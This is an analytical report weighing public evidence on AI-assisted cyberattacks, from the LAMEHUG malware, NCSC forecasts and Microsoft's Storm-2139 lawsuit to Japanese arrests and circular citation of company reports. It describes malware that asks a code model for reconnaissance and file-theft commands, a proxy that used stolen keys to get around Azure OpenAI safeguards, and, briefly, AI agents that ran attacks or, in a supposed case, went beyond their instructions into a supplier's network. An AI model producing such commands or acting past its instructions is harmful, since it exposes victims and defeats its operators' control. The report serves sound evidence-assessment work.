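Ukraine's national CERT, CERT-UA, published a technical alert that outsiders could test unusually well. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) describes LAMEHUG, CERT-UA's name for malware that queries a language model while it runs. On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA learned that emails with a malicious attachment were circulating among government bodies. They appeared to come from a ministry representative, and the attackers had sent them from a hacked account. CERT-UA published the alert on 17 July.

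Google described the same malware that November under its own name, PROMPTSTEAL. Together the two accounts explain how it works:

1. The victim opens a program disguised as a document or an AI image generator. The image generator keeps the victim busy with questions about the picture.
2. In the background, the program sends a request to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code, through Hugging Face. The attackers wrote the request in plain English and stored it in the program.
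3. The request asks for a one-line Windows command that will collect details of the computer's hardware, running programs and network, and save them in a text file.
4. A second request asks for a command to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders.
5. The program runs whatever commands the model returns, without checking them.
6. It sends the results to a server that the attackers control. CERT-UA found that they had put this part of the operation on other people's hacked servers.

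Anyone with a copy of the malware can find the requests and the model's name inside it. These are much better evidence of AI use than neat comments in a script. Researchers at the software company Splunk also intercepted the model's replies and reconstructed the Windows commands. The AI Incident Database lists another analysis, by the security company Cato Networks.

In their reconstruction, Splunk's researchers may not have received exactly the commands that ran on a particular official's computer, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. An investigator would need that computer's records to find out which commands ran.

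LAMEHUG is also one of the few cases where an outsider can judge how much the AI did. The attackers decided what to steal, which folders to search and where to send the files. The model only turned two written requests into commands, and did not choose a target or react to what it found. But an outsider can't tell from the malware whether the attackers also used AI to write the program or the emails.

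The benefit to the attackers looks small. They could have written the commands into the program themselves, as in ordinary malware, and CrowdStrike judged that LAMEHUG worked no better than such malware. Leaving the commands out may help the file get past a security product that searches for them, but the malware stops working if Hugging Face cancels the attackers' access or the victim's network blocks the site.

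The evidence clearly shows that somebody sent the malware to Ukrainian officials, but it is weaker on whether the attackers stole anything. CERT-UA found at least two more versions of the malware, which sent stolen data out in different ways, but it did not say how many computers were infected or describe any stolen documents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings strengthen the case somewhat. It classed PROMPTSTEAL as malware that attackers had used in real operations, and said it was the first malware it had seen query a language model in such operations. It classed PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code, as experimental and not yet able to break into a victim's device or network. Both programs query a model, so finding such queries in malware does not show that anyone has used the malware in an attack.

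Google says it discovered the malware in June 2025, before CERT-UA received its first report. If the date is right, Google found the malware independently. Outsiders can't confirm the date, because Google published almost four months after CERT-UA. But Google also described newer samples with better-disguised code and a different way of communicating with the attackers, so it evidently had information beyond CERT-UA's alert.

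Google runs AI models, but here it acted as a malware researcher. The requests went to Qwen through Hugging Face, so Google would not have seen them in its Gemini records. Hugging Face could have searched its own records for the same two requests and counted them. Google thinks the malware probably used stolen access tokens, so the names on the accounts may have belonged to other victims.

### Why the link to APT28 is less certain

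CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate" confidence but, as Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out, did not explain why. Outsiders have little public evidence with which to check the link. The emails came from a hacked account and the servers belonged to other people, so tracing either leads first to another victim. The program sends two requests to a public model, and any competent programmer could have written it.

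CERT-UA may well have had better evidence, such as a connection to an earlier attack or secret intelligence. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has more experience of Russian hacking than almost any other country. It also has an interest in publicising Russian attacks, which is a reason to want independent evidence for the attribution. But this is little reason to doubt the description of the malware, which other researchers could check.

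Several later statements also link LAMEHUG to APT28, but they may not be independent confirmation. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) repeats the attribution with the same moderate confidence, but CERT-UA is part of SSSCIP, a Ukrainian government service. Google Threat Intelligence Group names APT28 without giving a confidence level or its reasons, so readers can't tell whether it reached that conclusion itself. The public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK lists APT28 as having used LAMEHUG against targets in Ukraine, also without a confidence level, so somebody who read only the catalogue would think the attribution more certain than CERT-UA did.

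### What the UK has observed and what it expects

Since January 2024, the NCSC has published general assessments of how attackers use AI. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public material. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The public version contains the conclusions but none of the cases behind them.

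Its successor, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028 and draws on the same mix of sources. The NCSC released it with its annual review on 3 November 2026. The table shows how the agency's judgements have developed. The last row is based on reports of the annual review by a trade association and a trade magazine.

| Date | What attackers already do with AI | What the NCSC expected |
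|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Attackers of every type use it "to varying degrees" | More advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 |
| May 2025 | They "almost certainly" use it to research victims, find and exploit flaws, deceive people, write basic malware and process stolen data | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 |
| November 2026 | No use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack | AI-powered malware "highly likely" in ransomware attacks on vital UK services by 2028 |

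Only the middle column covers things that have happened, and "almost certainly" shows that its 2025 entry is a judgement rather than a count of cases. The 2026 finding is closer to direct evidence. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), by the UK technology industry's trade association, techUK, presents it as based on the NCSC's incident data. The finding implies that the NCSC has seen attackers use AI in real attacks, but it doesn't show how many did so or how the agency could tell.

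Two accounts of the NCSC annual review give different versions of its forecast for 2028. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, AI-powered malware will "likely" feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the review as saying "highly likely". On the government's probability yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent.

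The two articles also differ on how foreign governments will use AI. The trade association wrote that states would "be able to use AI" in their operations by 2028, while the magazine wrote that Russia, China and others would use it routinely. The magazine's version fits better with the NCSC's earlier judgment, in January 2024, that state attackers were already using AI.

A forecast published earlier in 2026 was about a different kind of attack. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Attackers could do that without AI-powered malware, so the two forecasts may have different probabilities.

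### Comparison with the AI companies' cases

The NCSC's annual review covers September 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the last nine months of that period, so the two should be comparable. Anthropic wrote that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations in the report, while the NCSC found no new class of attack.

These findings are compatible. Stealing sign-in tokens, as in the ShinyHunters case, is a familiar kind of attack, whether a person or an agent does it. The NCSC also considers AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review. Anthropic claims this has already happened in particular cases, and the NCSC's general judgement neither confirms nor contradicts that claim.

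The incident figures don't settle the question either. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: flaws in internet-facing systems, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. An AI agent could use any of them, so a national agency could correctly record AI-assisted break-ins like those in the FortiGate case as ordinary ones.

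The AI companies' more modest reports agree quite closely with the NCSC. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that in the last three months of 2025 attackers used AI to become more productive at researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware. All three are on the NCSC's May 2025 list. The agreement is useful because Google can see how attackers use Gemini, while the NCSC has classified intelligence. But the NCSC also uses industry knowledge, which may include Google's, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

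The NCSC was more sceptical than some AI companies about full autonomy. In May 2025 it thought skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop" until 2027. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered that September fits this forecast well, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Later cases, such as the ShinyHunters thefts and the attack by OpenAI's agent on Hugging Face, fit it less well.

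This doesn't show that the NCSC was wrong. It was forecasting "advanced" attacks, and stealing tokens with known methods arguably doesn't qualify. Events with a 25 to 35 per cent chance also happen fairly often. But the forecast predates all of these cases, so it isn't evidence that an AI company exaggerated what its model did in 2026.

The NCSC also expected AI to help novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists "from a low base", mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The French-speaking hacktivist described by Anthropic, who broke into at least 14 organisations in a month, seems to have achieved more than that, but may have been more skilled than the novices the NCSC had in mind.

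In May 2025, the NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automation, including rapid changes to malware to evade detection. Sixteen months later, Anthropic described how GTG-20006's agents did this. The forecast makes Anthropic's account easier to believe because it shows that experts expected attackers to try this, but it can't confirm the account because it didn't depend on anything GTG-20006 did.

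Government tests of AI models have a similar limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The institute's own tests are good evidence that models can complete long hacking tasks without a person, but they don't show that any attacker has got a model to do so.

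### What an agency would have to add

The best government evidence would be an advisory that adds the agency's own findings about an operation an AI company had already disclosed. These would be details the company had not published, such as the date of a break-in, the hash of a file from a victim's computer, or the number of victims who found the attacker in their logs. ThaiCERT's second-hand warning about the hotel Wi-Fi attacks did not meet this standard. The same standard applies to the US intelligence community's 2026 reference to an AI-assisted extortion case.

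An agency could also confirm part of a case without mentioning AI. For example, if CISA reported that a foreign group had copied a database from a chemical company in September 2025, and listed the addresses the group used, Anthropic could compare those addresses with its records of the espionage campaign. A match would support Anthropic's account of the break-in and the infrastructure, but not its account of how much of the work Claude did.

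### Why agencies publish so little

Secrecy is the most obvious reason agencies don't publish the cases behind their judgements. An intelligence agency that is reading a hacking group's messages may know exactly how the group uses AI, but publishing the details could help the group find the leak. The agency may instead publish a general judgement, as the NCSC does, and keep the case secret. Outsiders then can't tell whether a sentence in an assessment draws on ten well-documented attacks or on one.

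Naming a state has diplomatic consequences, so a government may wait for a suitable moment, ask allies to join it or decide to say nothing. An AI company doesn't have to weigh those consequences, although it may worry about its business in the country it accuses. The lack of a government attribution is therefore weak evidence against a company's claim about who was responsible.

Delay is also a problem. CERT-UA published its alert only seven days after the first report of LAMEHUG, but the NCSC's annual review came out in November 2026, when the earliest incidents in it were 14 months old. By then, the AI companies and the victims may have deleted the records needed to follow up on those incidents.

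Agencies also depend on companies for information, especially about new models. For instance, NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* relays what Anthropic says about Claude Mythos Preview. This is reasonable in advice to businesses, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's statements.

The NCSC finished its May 2025 assessment before Anthropic disclosed its main extortion and espionage cases, so it can't have relied on Anthropic's reports of them. The November 2026 assessment came after those disclosures and uses "industry knowledge" and public sources. If it agrees with Anthropic about how attackers use AI, some of that agreement may come from Anthropic's own reports. The NCSC could remove this doubt, probably without revealing a source, by marking which judgements its classified intelligence and own incident data would support without other evidence.

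## What court cases and police actions put on record

Courts can order people to hand over evidence and punish them for lying under oath, so a legal record can be stronger evidence than a company's report or an agency's assessment. But many court documents contain only one side's accusations. Before relying on one, a reader needs to know who vouched for it and whether anyone had a chance to dispute it.

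### Accusations, admissions and findings

The table describes American practice. Other countries often publish less.

| Document | Who vouches for it | Has the other side answered? | What the public can usually read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil complaint | The person or company suing, through lawyers | No | All of it, though a judge may seal it at first |
| Sworn declaration | A witness, who can be prosecuted for lying | Only if the opponent responds | The text, sometimes without the exhibits |
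| Search warrant | An investigator swears to the facts and a judge approves the search | No | Nothing until a judge unseals it |
| Indictment | A grand jury that has heard only the prosecution | No | The charges, but little of the evidence |
| Guilty plea | The defendant | Yes, by admitting the charge | The plea and often a statement of agreed facts |
| Verdict | A jury or judge, after a trial | Yes | The testimony and most exhibits |
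| Arrest or seizure notice | The police, prosecutors or company announcing it | No | A short announcement |

A judge must find probable cause to sign a search warrant, and a grand jury must find it to approve an indictment. Probable cause means reasonable grounds for the accusation, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction.

A guilty plea is strong evidence because the defendant is admitting something that may send them to prison. It is weaker evidence for details that don't affect the punishment, because the defendant has little reason to dispute, for example, whether a chatbot wrote a third of a script or all of it. A jury's verdict can also leave such details open, because juries normally announce only whether the defendant is guilty of each charge.

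A single document can mix allegations and requests with orders a court has already granted, and these carry very different weight. In a notice about its 2026 lawsuit over two malware programs, Amadey and StealC, Microsoft alleges that the defendants broke the law, says it has obtained a temporary restraining order, and asks for a longer injunction and a final judgment. At the time of the notice, a judge had granted only the restraining order.

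### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is probably the most detailed public court record of people abusing an AI service. Microsoft accuses the group of stealing its customers' keys to the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for businesses, and using them to make thousands of prohibited images, some of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The case does not involve an AI breaking into anything.

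Microsoft filed the complaint on 19 December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that it sued ten people, whose names it did not yet know, under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and organised crime. The court kept the complaint sealed until January, as Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* explains. This presumably stopped the group from moving its website before Microsoft could seize it.

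Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, alleges that the scheme worked like this:

1. The group stole API keys from several of Microsoft's customers.
2. A user typed a description of a picture into de3u, a program that the group gave out through a public web page.
3. The program sent the request to a proxy server, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key.
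4. Microsoft's service accepted the key and made the picture.
5. The proxy saved a copy on an Amazon server in Virginia, logged the prompt and sent the picture back to the user.

If the allegations are right, two sets of records once existed for each picture. Microsoft keeps prompts and images for up to 30 days, unless it has allowed the customer to turn off storage, and the proxy kept its own log. An investigator who recovered the proxy's log could compare it with whatever Microsoft had preserved. The pictures are also evidence, because Microsoft's service adds a label to each file identifying the service as the source. But the group's software could remove that label, so an unlabelled picture might still have come from Microsoft.

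The public can check very little of this. Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its filings to stop them from spreading further, according to *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a blog post it published on the same day as the amended complaint. That is a good reason to withhold sexual images of real people, but without the material, outsiders cannot check Microsoft's count of "thousands".

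The blog post and the complaint differ on how the group got the keys. In the post, Microsoft wrote that members used customer credentials "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, it told the court that exactly how the group had obtained all of the keys was "unknown", and said that keys can leak through public code and data breaches. The complaint is the safer source, because a court can penalise lawyers who make factual claims without a reasonable basis.

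The judge's main action so far has been to let Microsoft seize a website. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists a report of the authorisation on 10 January 2025. To get an order like this, a company has to convince the judge that it will probably win. But the judge may hear only from the company, and at the time Microsoft could not identify the defendants. The order is therefore stronger evidence that the website was part of the scheme than it is for the later accusations against particular people.

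The seizure also produced new evidence. Members discussed the case in online channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and some suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame one another. These messages did not come from Microsoft's account records, so they give some independent support to its description of the group. But the emails are weak evidence of who did what, because their senders were trying to shift blame.

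In February 2025, Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It told the court it had learned Yadegarnia's identity through investigation and discovery. Discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence from opponents and outsiders, such as a company that hosts a suspect's website.

Microsoft has published little of its evidence for these names. For the alias "Fiz", which it attributes to Yadegarnia, it showed a LinkedIn profile with no followers and an anonymous post claiming that Fiz had leaked his own first name on programming sites. Anyone could have created either. Microsoft may have much better evidence from discovery, but the identifications remain allegations.

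The public record has the least detail on the suspects whom American police could most easily arrest. Microsoft identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld both names to protect possible criminal investigations. It also dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

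No arrest or judgment seems to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions up to June 2026, calls Storm-2139 "FizzDogg" and mentions only the seizure. The same list reports prison sentences in Egypt for members of the phishing service Fake ONNX, and arrests in Nigeria linked to another, RaccoonO365. Microsoft would probably have announced a similar success against Storm-2139, unless a court had sealed the case. The list also describes the group's abuse without the word "alleged", although no court appears to have found that it took place.

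### Judgments without a trial

If the four people never respond, Microsoft could ask for a default judgment. An American court then normally accepts the complaint's factual claims as true, except for the amount of damages, and decides whether they establish a breach of the law. The judgment has legal force, but nobody has cross-examined a witness or offered another explanation.

Microsoft has won several hacking cases by default. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction against Thallium, a group that Microsoft links to North Korea. A more junior judge had recommended this, and nobody objected. Citing the judgment as proof that North Korea was responsible would mostly mean citing Microsoft's own complaint.

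Judges still check these requests. In a case about the Necurs botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the court reviewed the recommendation for clear errors and gave Microsoft judgment on five of its claims, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. But the review mainly covered the paperwork and the law.

Foreign defendants occasionally respond to lawsuits. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, describes Google's lawsuit against two men it accused of running a botnet. The men persuaded the judge to cancel an initial default, arguing that Google had not properly served them, that the court had no authority over them and that they had a good defence, but she later entered a default judgment against them.

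### The Japanese cases

Japanese police have reported several cases in which suspects allegedly used AI to help with a hacking attack or to write malware. That makes these cases closer to the AI companies' misuse reports than Storm-2139 is.

| Case | Latest reported stage | What the AI reportedly did | Public basis for the AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware written in Kawasaki | Conviction, 2024 | Supplied information for the malware | The man's admission and a police summary |
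| Rakuten Mobile | Three arrests, reported in February 2025 | Helped to write or speed up a login program | Police and press reports |
| Kaikatsu Club internet cafés | Arrests in December 2025 and July 2026 | Helped to write a program that took member records | A police summary and the first suspect's admission of the charges |
| Bandai Channel | Arrest, July 2026 | Helped to write or convert a program that cancelled accounts | The suspect's reported statement and a police summary |

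OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed any of these cases from its own records. The police may well have found conversations on the suspects' devices, but the public evidence is mostly what the suspects admitted and what the police told reporters.

The Kawasaki case was believed to be Japan's first over malware made with generative AI, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old, in May 2024. They believed he had used his home computer and smartphone to combine information from AI tools into a program that could lock files and demand a ransom. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he admitted the allegations and said he thought he "could do anything" with AI. The Tokyo District Court convicted him that October and gave him a suspended sentence.

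Hayashi's remark is about his own confidence, so it is weak evidence of how much the AI added to his abilities. He was convicted of creating the malware, so the conviction does not show that he attacked anyone with it.

In the Rakuten Mobile case, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over fraudulent phone contracts. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) cites Japanese press reports that the boys developed a program using ChatGPT. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, which draws on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, instead reports that they made the program themselves and used ChatGPT to make it faster and more efficient.

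According to Automaton, they bought around two billion sets of IDs and passwords and opened more than 1,000 phone lines. Two billion is many times the population of Japan, so most of the passwords can't have belonged to Rakuten Mobile's customers. Criminals commonly use programs that try a long list of passwords until some work, and writing one doesn't require a chatbot.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes what appears to be the same break-in, in which an outsider used illegally obtained passwords to reach customers' private information. The ministry relied on Rakuten Mobile's report to it, so this is the victim's account to a regulator.

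In the attack on the Kaikatsu Club internet cafés, a 17-year-old from Osaka allegedly took about 7.25 million sets of members' information. He admitted the charges and told police that finding weaknesses in systems was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). In July 2026, police arrested a second suspect, from Tokyo, who denies parts of the allegations, according to *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. The attack used the program that the Osaka boy had developed with ChatGPT, so the public might eventually learn more about how he made it from a dispute over who ran it.

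The Bandai Channel case shows how a claim about AI can grow as people repeat it. On 4 November 2025, somebody cancelled 46,812 accounts on this anime streaming service. Police arrested a 15-year-old boy, who reportedly admitted it. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the source code himself, found it slow, asked ChatGPT and finished the program in another programming language. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that, according to police, he developed the program using ChatGPT. The headline of Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* calls the program "ChatGPT-generated malware".

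All three descriptions could refer to the same program, but they suggest very different answers about how much of the work ChatGPT did. The boy's version is the most specific. He had some reason to exaggerate his skill, but he also had a reason to blame the chatbot, which could have made him look less responsible. The other details fit his version. Police said that he had found the flaw by analysing the service's data traffic, and Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he had been programming since primary school. An investigator would have to compare his first version of the code with ChatGPT's replies to settle the question.

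After the company blocked his access, the boy changed his IP address about 30 times, but investigators identified him from communication records, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). They did not need ChatGPT to find him, so the evidence for the attack and for the person behind it looks stronger than the evidence for what the AI did.

The public may never see the rest of the evidence, because Japan's family courts normally handle cases against people under 20 and their hearings are closed. Some serious cases move to an ordinary criminal court, where more of the evidence could come out.

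### Warrants for chatbot records

Police can also get a suspect's conversations from the AI company. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) analysed what a Forbes journalist described as the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The case concerned websites for child sexual abuse material, not hacking. An undercover agent had been chatting with the sites' unidentified administrator, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators could then ask OpenAI to find the account that contained them.

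This is a good way to get independent evidence. The agent already had the text when OpenAI searched for it, so a match would link the person in the chat to a ChatGPT account without relying on OpenAI's judgement about who its user was. Police could try the same in a hacking case if the attacker had left a distinctive AI-written script on the victim's machine. But the AI company might have to search the conversations of many people who are not suspects, and courts may be reluctant to allow that.

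In the sworn statement, the investigator explains why the government wanted the data. The investigator wrote it before the search, so it can't show what OpenAI handed over or how useful that was. The headline of Heise's *Precedent* makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT data identified the administrator.

In another case, the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Stanford CIS (2026) explains that the FBI already knew who the suspect was and could ask for a particular account. The warrant is still sealed, and the law the FBI relied on is unknown.

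There may be many more sealed warrants, including some for hackers' accounts. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" like the one in the OpenAI case, *U.S. v. Hoehner*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). If prosecutors used such records at trial, the defence could question how the AI company had stored them and whether someone else had used the account, but nobody outside the company gets to ask those questions about a misuse report.

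### North Korean IT workers

The North Korean job scheme is a rare case where AI companies' reports and US criminal convictions cover the same kind of activity. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the workers it had found depended on Claude to write code and communicate in English. It believed AI had let people without the necessary skills get and keep technical jobs.

The best-known conviction is that of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept employers' laptops at her home so that workers abroad would appear to be in the United States. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and that July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The US Justice Department said the scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

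Her plea strongly supports the claim that such a scheme existed and used stolen American identities, but it does not confirm what the AI companies say about AI. She admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and none of these crimes depends on how the workers wrote their code. The prosecutors' public account was about identities, laptops and wages, and did not connect her to the accounts that Anthropic closed.

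Chapman's part in the scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, so it began about two years before ChatGPT came out. North Koreans could evidently get these jobs without a chatbot. AI may since have opened the scheme to less skilled workers, as Anthropic claims, but testing that would require evidence such as interview recordings or work samples from before and after the workers started using AI.

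In December 2024, prosecutors also announced an indictment in Missouri of 14 North Koreans, whom they accused of earning at least $88 million over about six years. Named officials made the accusation, and a grand jury found it plausible. The indictment supports the link to North Korea, but less strongly than Chapman's plea supports the existence of the scheme, because none of the 14 has had to answer the charges in court.

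Outside these cases, the US government has said that the workers use AI. In January 2025 the FBI warned employers that North Korean applicants were using AI and face-swapping software in video interviews. The FBI did not identify the interviews or publish the recordings, so its warning is a general statement, like those of the national cyber agencies.

### Why a court may never examine the AI's role

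Many of the hackers in AI companies' most serious cases will probably never stand trial. China, Russia and North Korea do not hand over their own citizens to American courts, and an American criminal trial normally can't start without the defendant. Prosecutors can still charge them, which makes it risky for them to travel. But prosecutors may hold back for the same secrecy reasons as the cyber agencies, so the lack of an indictment over the 2025 Claude espionage campaign is weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

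Criminals are easier to bring to court when they are in countries that cooperate with each other. If police caught the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, a trial could examine who they were and what they stole, but it might produce little evidence about Anthropic's claim that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

Prosecutors in a computer intrusion case generally have to prove that the defendant deliberately gained access without permission. The charge is the same whether the defendant typed each command, ran a script or gave the job to an AI agent. Prosecutors may still use conversations with a chatbot, because a request for help getting into a particular hospital's network is good evidence of intent. But one such request could be enough, so they would have no reason to work out what percentage of the commands the model wrote, and a judge might consider that a poor use of the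 jury's time.

The AI's share of the work would matter if a defendant claimed that an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Suppose a man asks an agent to test his own company's website, and the agent finds a password and uses it to enter a supplier's network. If he says he never wanted that, the court would have to examine what he told the agent, what it did next and whether he noticed in time to stop it. Both sides would want the full conversation and the supplier's logs, and defence experts could challenge the AI company's interpretation of its records.

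## How one company's report comes to look like several sources

The 2025 Claude espionage campaign appears in news articles, a catalogue of attack techniques, a database of AI incidents and letters from members of Congress. Nearly everything these documents contain about the break-ins comes from Anthropic, though the number of documents makes the case look well documented.

Circular reporting of this kind usually builds up gradually:

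1. An AI company publishes a finding from its own records.
2. Journalists rewrite it and name the company as their source.
3. Databases and other companies' annual reports pick it up, either from the company or from the press.
4. An official mentions the case as an example and doesn't name a source.
5. Somebody writing later finds the official's remark, the database entry and the articles, and cites them as separate confirmations.

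If the AI company then cites the official's remark as support, it is indirectly citing its own report. This can happen without anyone lying, since each writer may have copied the previous one accurately and left out only that there was a single source.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a reported break-in is as likely to have happened as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. A source then reports that it happened. If that source would publish such a report 80 per cent of the time when the break-in was real and 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the report is four times as likely in the first situation. It therefore multiplies the odds by four. Three independent sources of this quality would give:

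1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a chance of about 98.5%

If two of the three only repeat the first, the sum is different:

1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, or a chance of 80%

Each copy leaves the odds that the break-in happened unchanged, because a website that rewrites company announcements would have run the same article either way. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will put the chance of a false report at 1 in 65 instead of the correct 1 in 5.

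The numbers are invented, and they would differ for each claim in a report.

### Tracing a claim to its first evidence

1. Write down the exact claim, with its unit and any hedge. "Targeted 30 organisations" and "broke into 30 organisations" need different evidence.
2. Follow the citation for that sentence, not for the article as a whole.
3. If there is no citation, compare the details with earlier accounts. The same figures, the same list in the same order or the same mistake all suggest copying.
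4. Note what each version changed. A detail that first appears halfway along the chain needs a source of its own.
5. At the earliest version, find out what the writer had seen. It may have been a log, a conversation, a file or only somebody else's summary.
6. Count those first records instead of the publications.

Shared mistakes are especially useful for tracing a claim to its source. Anthropic's full report on the espionage campaign describes thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. The web announcement that accompanied it on 13 November 2025 originally gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected the announcement the next day, but the wrong figure remains in reposts. An article that contains it almost certainly got it, directly or indirectly, from the uncorrected announcement, because a victim who had measured the traffic would not have made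 the same error.

### The espionage campaign in two databases

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the ATT&CK catalogue, lists the espionage campaign as C0062. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, divides the operation into 26 techniques and sub-techniques. All 26 cite the same source, and only the summary at the top cites a second. The details closely follow Anthropic's November 2025 report, down to the types of open-source tools the attackers used.

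A later Anthropic study also suggests that MITRE worked from the published report. Guru and colleagues mapped banned accounts onto ATT&CK and counted 30 techniques for this group. They name three: signing in to other machines over SSH (a standard remote-access method), exploiting remote services, and packing stolen data into archives. None of these is among MITRE's 26, and an analyst with access to Anthropic's account records would probably have included them.

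The catalogue entry differs from Anthropic's account in two other ways. It calls the attackers a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence" that they were state-sponsored. But it describes operations, from scouting to data theft, "at approximately 30 entities". A reader could easily take this to mean 30 thefts, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

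The relationship between Anthropic and MITRE could become more circular. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, and says the company is discussing possible changes with MITRE. Its main example is the espionage campaign. If MITRE adds such a category, a later reader might treat it as independent evidence that these attacks are common, even though Anthropic's own case helped create it.

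Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and published its report in November, but the same article says the company disrupted the campaign in November. A researcher who listed incidents from both the article and the report could count the campaign twice.

The AI Incident Database, which collects press coverage of harm involving AI, lists the campaign as incident 1263 and appears to include 34 reports on it, a count that reflects how much attention the case received. One of them, AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025), relies entirely on Anthropic's report and quotes nobody outside the company. It also changes Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent from a share of "tactical" work to a share of "offensive" work.

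Another article in the database, from BleepingComputer, quotes critics of Anthropic's report. Their objections are useful, but the critics had not seen the victims' systems either.

### Verizon's 793 actors and Anthropic's 832 accounts

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a widely read annual study of data breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report. Its 2026 edition includes a section on attackers' use of AI. Security Point Break (2026) reported on 20 May that 793 malicious actors had sought help from AI, with the median actor seeking help with 15 attack techniques. Two weeks later, Guru and colleagues published their study of 832 accounts, with a median of 16 techniques.

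These reports agree almost perfectly because they describe largely the same accounts, although they look like separate studies by a telecoms company and an AI company. Anthropic says in a footnote to its study that it gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data, then extended it to 12 months for its own publication. According to jcmunera, a personal blog, all 793 actors had used Claude, and Anthropic had taken action against them for breaking its rules.

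| | Verizon's AI section | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Data | 11 months | 12 months |
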